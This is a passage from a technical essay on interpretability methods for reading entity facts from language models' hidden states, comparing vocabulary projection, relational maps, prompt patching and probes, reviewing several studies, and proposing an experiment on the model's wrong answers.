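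The correction is also unsuitable for facts that the model learned in training. For Miles Davis, the plain prompt would be "The occupation of Miles Davis", which the model answers with "musician". Suppose the patched prompt scores "musician" at 4 and "actor" at 2, and the plain prompt scores them at 6 and 1. The corrected scores are −2 and 1, so the correction has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. To read a learned fact, the researcher should instead subtract the scores for the prompt with the placeholder "x" still in it, which capture what the question suggests without the person's name.

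### Matched controls for each method

A fair comparison needs controls that change only the information in the hidden state. The table shows the controls above adapted to each method, using Miles Davis's occupation as the example.

| Method | Random labels | Swapped entity | No entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | Choose the layer again using shuffled labels | Check how highly "musician" ranks in the states of politicians | Project the average state of many people |
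| Linear relational embedding | Choose the layer and $\beta$ again using shuffled labels | Apply the map to a politician's state and look for "musician" | Set $\beta$ to 0, so that every person gets the same output |
| Prompt patching | Choose the layers and the prompt again using shuffled labels | Patch in a politician's state and look for "musician" | Leave "x" in the prompt and generate as many answers as there are target layers |
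| Supervised probe | Retrain on occupations shuffled among people with the same native language | Give the probe a politician's state and count how often it returns "musician" | Always return the most common occupation |

Each control has to follow the same scoring rule as the real test. If patching gets 28 attempts and 20 tokens with Miles Davis's state, it should get the same with the politician's. The gap between the two scores then measures selectivity for any of the methods. It also makes any-layer scoring much less misleading, because both sides get the same number of chances for a lucky hit.

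Training-free methods need a shuffled-label control whenever a researcher uses labels to choose settings. For example, the best of GPT-J's 784 pairs of layers can score well partly by luck. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would measure how much luck adds to the score.

Swapping one entity for another can also test whether a readout separates related attributes, without training any directions. Replacing Miles Davis with an American politician should change the answer for occupation but not for country, and replacing him with a French jazz musician should do the reverse. If the answer for country changes when only the occupation differs, the readout probably relies on a mixture of the two.

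## Which method best matches what the model itself answers?

Suppose a model is asked about a little-known trombonist and answers that he is an actor. A readout is accurate if it matches the truth ("musician") and faithful if it matches the model's answer ("actor").

Faithfulness to the model's answers matters because a readout that repeats the model's mistakes is probably following the model's computation, whereas one that corrects them has either found information the model didn't use or learned the answer from its training labels. Predicting the model's answer isn't usually the goal, since anyone with access to the model can ask it.

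### Truth against agreement

In a hypothetical example, a model names the right occupation for 70 of 100 people. Readout A returns the true occupation for 65 of those 70 people and for 15 of the other 30. Readout B returns the model's answer for 60 of the 70 and for 20 of the other 30. In all other cases, neither readout returns the true occupation or the model's answer.

| | Model right (70 people) | Model wrong (30 people) | Matches the truth | Matches the model |
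|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout A | 65 correct | 15 correct | 80% | 65% |
| Readout B | 60 correct | 20 repeat the model's mistake | 60% | 80% |

A predicts facts about people more accurately, while B better matches the model's answers. If the researcher drops the 30 people the model gets wrong, as most comparisons do, A scores 93% and B scores 86%. The model's answer is correct for everyone left, so A appears better on both measures.

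In symbols, let $R$ be the readout's answer, $M$ the model's and $T$ the truth. The cases where the model is right cancel out:

$$P(R = M) - P(R = T) = P(R = M \neq T) - P(R = T \neq M)$$

For A the difference is −15 points and for B it is +20. All of it comes from the 30 people the filter removes.

A readout's accuracy is a poor measure of how often it matches the model's own answers. If a readout is correct for 80% of people and the model is correct for 70%, they could give the same answer for anywhere from 50% to 90% of people.

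The faithfulness scores that Hernandez and colleagues report for LRE have this problem. Rohweder and colleagues included the wrong answers, but their 71% on occupations combines right and wrong answers, so we can't tell how often LRE repeated a mistake.

### What a probe returns when the model is wrong

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the hidden state at the last token before the model answers. One was trained to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model chose. The table shows the correct-option probe's results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent.

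| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Probe agrees with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85 | 85 | 98 |
| MMLU STEM (science and maths exams) | 55 | 55 | 91 |
| MMLU Humanities | 59 | 62 | 78 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57 | 76 | 62 |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 60 | 89 | 59 |

On the STEM questions, the model was wrong 45.3% of the time, but the probe disagreed with it on only 8.9% of questions. Even if the model was wrong every time they disagreed, the probe repeated at least four fifths of its mistakes (36.4 of 45.3 points). The probe was trained on correct answers, so its labels wouldn't have taught it to do this. Such a probe apparently picks up the answer the model favours when the hidden state doesn't contain the right one. Readout A in the example never repeats a mistake, so real probes may match the model's answers more closely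 than A does.

On TruthfulQA and BBQ, the probe disagrees with the model much more often. Park and colleagues suggest that the model tends to give definite answers even when it should abstain. About half of the BBQ questions have "undetermined" as the right answer. On the age and religion questions, Llama chose it 13–27% of the time and the probe 38–51%. The hidden state must encode which option is "undetermined", but the probe could have learned from its labels how often to choose it.

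The probes trained on the model's own choices often matched those choices more than 90% of the time, making them the most faithful readouts in any of these studies. But they read a state after the model has processed the question and all the options. An entity state comes before the question, when the model may not yet have computed anything that determines its answer.

Probes for the truth and probes for the model's choice also rely on different directions. The angle between these directions was 60–80 degrees in middle layers and approached 90 degrees in later layers, which is about what random directions would give.

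### Predicting how much the model knows

An entity's hidden state can also be tested against the model's behaviour without reading any particular fact from it. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) used a probe to predict the share of questions about an entity that a model would answer correctly. They wrote about five questions on each of 3,472 entities, such as "In what city was George Washington born?" Pythia 12B answered 67% of 12 questions about Washington correctly.

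Their probe, called KEEN, reads the state at the end of "This document describes George Washington". It averages the states from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way up the network, after scaling each number to lie between 0 and 1. If $z$ is the result, the predicted accuracy is

$$\sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $\theta$ holds the learned weights and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the output between 0 and 1. The test entities did not appear in training.

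The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy. The "all tokens" probe receives the vocabulary projection of each state, which has one score per token, and the "50 tokens" probe receives only the 50 scores that mattered most.

| Input to the probe | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 6B | Pythia 12B | LLaMA2 7B | LLaMA2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden states | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
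| Vocabulary projection, all tokens | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Vocabulary projection, 50 tokens | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Entity's Wikipedia page views | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The near-perfect tie between the first two rows looks like good news for vocabulary projection, but it follows almost entirely from the algebra. Leaving out the normalisation steps,

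$$\theta \cdot (W_U h) = (W_U^\top \theta) \cdot h$$

so a linear probe on the token scores is also a linear probe on the state. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the state has numbers, so suitable token weights can nearly always reproduce any probe on the state. The tie shows that multiplying by the output matrix loses little information. It doesn't show that the top tokens are informative, because the probe still had to learn from labels how to weigh 30,000 to 50,000 scores.

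The version with 50 tokens loses 0.04 to 0.11 of correlation, but it shows what the probe relies on. In Pythia 12B, "Senator" and "Players" raise the predicted accuracy, and word fragments such as "imi" lower it. This suggests that some of KEEN's success comes from recognising types of entity that the model answers questions about accurately. A probe that relies on entity type would give an obscure senator a high score whether or not the model answered questions about that senator accurately.

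KEEN also can't identify which questions the model will get wrong or what it will answer. A correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 means the score accounts for 34% to 46% of the variation between entities. The score tends to be too high for entities the model knows little about and too low for those it knows well.

#### When the model changes and the probe does not

Another experiment by Gottesman and Geva separates stored knowledge from behaviour. They fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 entities, one entity at a time, and applied the KEEN probe they had trained earlier. For these entities, the model's accuracy rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18.

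For other entities, the model's accuracy fell after fine-tuning while the KEEN scores hardly moved. On 85 such entities that the researchers picked out, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, but the average KEEN score went from 0.46 to 0.49. KEEN therefore greatly overestimated the fine-tuned model's accuracy on these entities.

They then used patching to check whether the facts were still there. They gave the fine-tuned model a question, took the subject's states from an intermediate layer, and inserted them into the second-to-last layer, bypassing the fine-tuned layers in between. This raised accuracy by 0.24 on average, almost to its original level. Passing the intermediate states of the whole question to the original model's second-to-last layer worked about equally well.

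The researchers selected the 85 entities because they showed the mismatch, so they show that it can occur but not how common it is. Still, the recovery is good evidence that KEEN's scores reflected information in the states, since the patching used no labels about these facts. Although KEEN was trained on the model's behaviour, for these entities it predicted what the middle layers still held better than what the model would answer.

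### Right answers the model doesn't give

*Inside-Out* examines this gap for facts about entities. Its internal score comes from a probe that reads the hidden state after a question and a proposed answer, and estimates whether the answer is right. This probe judges an answer it is given, whereas a probe on an entity state has to produce one.

The test has about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label and a book's author. It leaves out occupations and countries because they are too easy to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the true answer if it was missing. A scoring method's knowledge of the fact is then

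$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

For example, one question for Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates were two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the candidates by the probability that the model would generate them put only three pairs in the right order, because "BMW" came first with 0.76. Ranking them by the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked if each was correct got five right. The probe got all eight right, but its highest probability was only 0.47, for "Volvo Buses", so with the usual threshold of 0.5 it would have rejected every candidate.

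The probe outperformed the best output-based score by an average of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Yet on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though none of the samples contained it.

Using the probe to choose among a model's sampled answers helps little in practice. Across the three models, picking the sample the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was always included among the candidates.

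#### Recognising a god and naming one

The gap is much wider in a study of mythology. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested 18 open models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters on 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten mythological traditions. A linear probe predicted the tradition from the hidden states of each god's name with 61% to 88% accuracy at the best layer. When asked to name the god who fills a role in a given tradition, the models answered correctly between 9% and 43% of the time.

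The probe and the model perform the task in opposite directions. The probe is given a sentence beginning "Thor embodies the role of" and has to return "Norse", while the model is given "Norse" and the role and has to return "Thor". Someone may know that Thor is Norse but fail to recall his name when asked for a Norse god, so success at the first task doesn't show that the answer to the second was available. Character patterns in the names alone were enough to score 60% on the probe's task, and the probe for one model, Gemma 4 E2B, barely exceeded that.

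Chelombitko and colleagues also tested the models on multiple-choice questions, with the ten traditions' names for the same role as options. Average accuracy was 67%, compared with 79% for the probe and 26% for free answers, so showing the models the names closed most of the gap between free answers and the probe. Five of the 18 models did better on the multiple-choice questions than their own probes, by up to 27 points, so probe accuracy is not an upper limit on the knowledge that can be elicited from a model.

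With vocabulary projection, the first token of the right name did not become the top prediction in at least 5% of cases until the last 12% of the layers. The layer where the probe worked best varied more between models, from early to late. The paper presents this as evidence that models encode a tradition before they turn it into a name. But the projection tested for a name and the probe for a tradition, and next-word predictions normally emerge late.

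Wrong answers are a problem for any test of faithfulness because there was no stable mistake for a readout to match. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. A model's success on one English wording predicted its success on another fairly well (the average correlation within a language was 0.57), but predicted its success on a wording in the tradition's own language much less well (0.29).

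The scoring key isn't always fair, either. It lists Thor as the Norse sky god, although the study notes that Odin is the chief one, so a model that answers "Odin" is probably marked wrong.

#### A good probe that couldn't correct the model

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to push a model towards the right answer when a probe found it in the hidden states. They used 400 patient cases, of which 144 described a medical danger. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 (45%), while a linear probe on its hidden states separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

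The study describes this as a 53-point gap between internal knowledge and output, but that figure is the difference between two different kinds of measure. The AUROC is the probability that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random harmless one, so it does not depend on a threshold. The 45% depends on how readily the model raises an alarm and on a parser that looks for particular emergency words in its reply.

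The cases also make the probe's task easier than it seems. Physicians wrote half of them, including 132 of the dangerous ones. The other half are real patient messages, including 188 of the 256 harmless ones. A probe that only recognised the source would flag 92% of the dangerous cases and clear 73% of the harmless ones, for an AUROC of about 0.83. Some of the probe's 0.982 could therefore reflect writing style. Scoring the probe separately on each source would help settle this.

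Adding a vector to the model's states at the highest strength made it catch 19 of the 79 dangers it had missed, but spoiled 4 of the 65 cases it had got right. At a tenth of that strength, the vector corrected 5 cases and spoiled 5, while a random vector corrected 7. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder changed nothing.

The steering failure is weaker evidence about the probe than the study's title suggests. The steering vector pointed from the average missed case to the average detected one, and its cosine similarity to the direction from harmless to dangerous cases was only 0.50. Steering along the probe's own direction might work better or worse.

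Reading only the top tokens from vocabulary projection would have missed most of this information. In the last layer, words such as "911" and "emergency" ranked about 13,000th on average for dangers the model detected and 16,000th for those it missed. Yet at layer 22, the difference in rank between the two groups was large compared with the variation within them. As in Tuomi's tests, comparing the scores of chosen words recovered more than reading the top tokens.

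Qwen's verdicts were correct in about 70% of these cases, so a perfect probe for danger would agree with them only about 70% of the time. The probe's accuracy would be of little use for predicting Qwen's answers to patients.

### Hidden knowledge or learning from the labels?

When a probe is more accurate than the model's own answers, it could be that the hidden state contains the answer and later layers fail to express it, or that the state contains only clues and the probe learned from its labels how to turn them into the answer.

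The probe in the Miles Davis toy example worked in the second way, since it learned from its labels that names from writing about music belong to musicians. If a probe gets the trombonist right like this, whether the model "knew" his occupation depends partly on the definition of knowing, but it would be wrong to say that the model already had the word available and didn't output it.

#### What the output already contains

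Before attributing a result to the hidden state, a researcher should check how much of the answer is already in the model's output scores. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which Qwen3 0.6B was asked whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe tested on kinds of argument it had not seen in training reached an AUROC of 0.964.

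The model answers yes when its score for "YES" exceeds its score for "NO". Calling the difference $m$, the rule is

$$\text{answer YES if } m > 0$$

Valid conclusions tended to have a higher $m$ than invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887, but $m$ was above zero for every conclusion. The ranking was fairly good but zero was the wrong threshold, and replacing it with a fitted one raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was 0.989 and that of $m$ was 0.980, so the hidden state added almost nothing beyond $m$.

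The same check on occupations would mean looking at the model's scores for "musician" as well as "actor". Results from Hernandez and colleagues suggest this would matter. When they prompted GPT-J to repeat a falsehood, the truth was hardly ever its top answer, but it was among the top three in 41% of cases, so much of the suppressed truth was still visible in the output.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the result in *Inside-Out*, though. Its measure compares answers to the same question, so a constant bias towards saying yes would raise all the scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Its output-based scores also include the model's judgement of each answer, and the probe still did better for all three models.

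Villuri and colleagues raise another objection to studies in which the model generates its own answers. In that setting, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat probes on hidden states, so a probe could be learning what correct answers tend to look like. In the Volvo example, the probe might have learned that a manufacturer's name often shares a word with its product.

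The probe in *Inside-Out* must have learned something other than a preference for likely answers. Its training examples could have taught that preference, because they paired the model's preferred answer, which was correct, with a wrong answer sampled at random from less likely ones. But a probe that had learned only this would rank an answer the model never generated last, and on 9% of questions the probe ranked such an answer first. The study also removed overlaps between the training and test facts, so the probe is unlikely to have relied on memorised answers.

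#### Evidence without labelled answers

The strongest support for hidden knowledge comes from readouts that can't have learned the missing fact from labels. The recovery of lost accuracy after fine-tuning is one case. Another is LRE, because its map comes from the model's derivatives. In a second set of baited prompts, Hernandez and colleagues stated a falsehood once and told GPT-J to repeat it exactly. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in 3% of cases, and LRE did so in 63%.

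The map matched GPT-J's next word on at most 40% of the baited prompts, but it matched the answer GPT-J gives without the bait 63% of the time. The researchers had chosen facts that GPT-J completes correctly without the bait, so the 63% measures both accuracy and faithfulness to the model's ordinary answer.

Labels are a bigger concern for facts the model never learned. On PersonaQA, patching worked just as well with hidden states from a model that lacked the facts. Running the same test on a probe that is more accurate than the model's own answers would be a fairly direct way to distinguish the two interpretations.

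### The experiment that is missing

None of the studies described here scored vocabulary projection, prompt patching and a supervised probe against a model's wrong answers about the same entities. The baited prompts come closest, but the model's mistakes there came from the prompt and not from gaps in its knowledge, and the test didn't include patching or a classifier. The experiment would not be hard to run:

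1. Choose 1,500 people, from famous to obscure, and a list of about 30 occupations. Ask the model for each person's occupation in five wordings, and record its most common answer and how often the wordings agree.
2. Save each person's entity state from a neutral sentence such as "This document describes Miles Davis".
3. Use 500 people to choose layers and prompts and to train two probes, one on the true occupations and one on the model's answers.
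4. On the other 1,000 people, let every method give exactly one answer from the list.
5. For the people the model gets wrong, count separately how often each method returns the truth, the model's mistake or some other occupation.

Step 4 needs a single answer because, under any-layer scoring, patching could produce both "musician" and "actor" for the trombonist and get credit for matching both the truth and the model.

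If the model is right about 70% of people, it will be wrong about 300 of the 1,000, and those 300 can be used to test how each method handles the model's mistakes. A match rate near 50% on them would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A readout can't be expected to match the model's answers more often than the model's answers to different wordings of the same question match each other.

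A control is also necessary because the model's mistakes probably favour common occupations. A readout that often returns "actor" would match many of those mistakes by chance. Shuffling the model's wrong answers among people with the same true occupation and recounting the matches would show how many to expect by chance.

The probe trained on the model's own answers would probably match them best, because it learns to predict them. Its lead could be much smaller than expected from the 90% agreement that Park and colleagues report, because it would read the entity's hidden state rather than the state just before an answer. Judging by the STEM questions, the probe trained on true occupations should also repeat some of the model's mistakes.

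In theory, patching should be the most faithful of the training-free methods, because it runs the model's own layers on the entity state and so should reproduce mistakes that arise in those layers. In practice, it often fails to recover what the model knows. On GPT-J it recovered roughly half of the facts the model could state, even with 28 attempts. If it recovered half of the 70 right answers in the worked example and repeated all 30 mistakes, it would agree with the model on 65% of people, the same as readout A.

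It is less clear how well vocabulary projection matches the model's own answers. The highest-scoring tokens for the entity state mostly relate to the next word, and KEEN needed labels to find the useful ones among the rest. If the scores are limited to a fixed list of occupations, the method might still rank the model's mistaken answer above the correct one often enough to be informative, particularly when the model favours that answer because of a strong association with the name.
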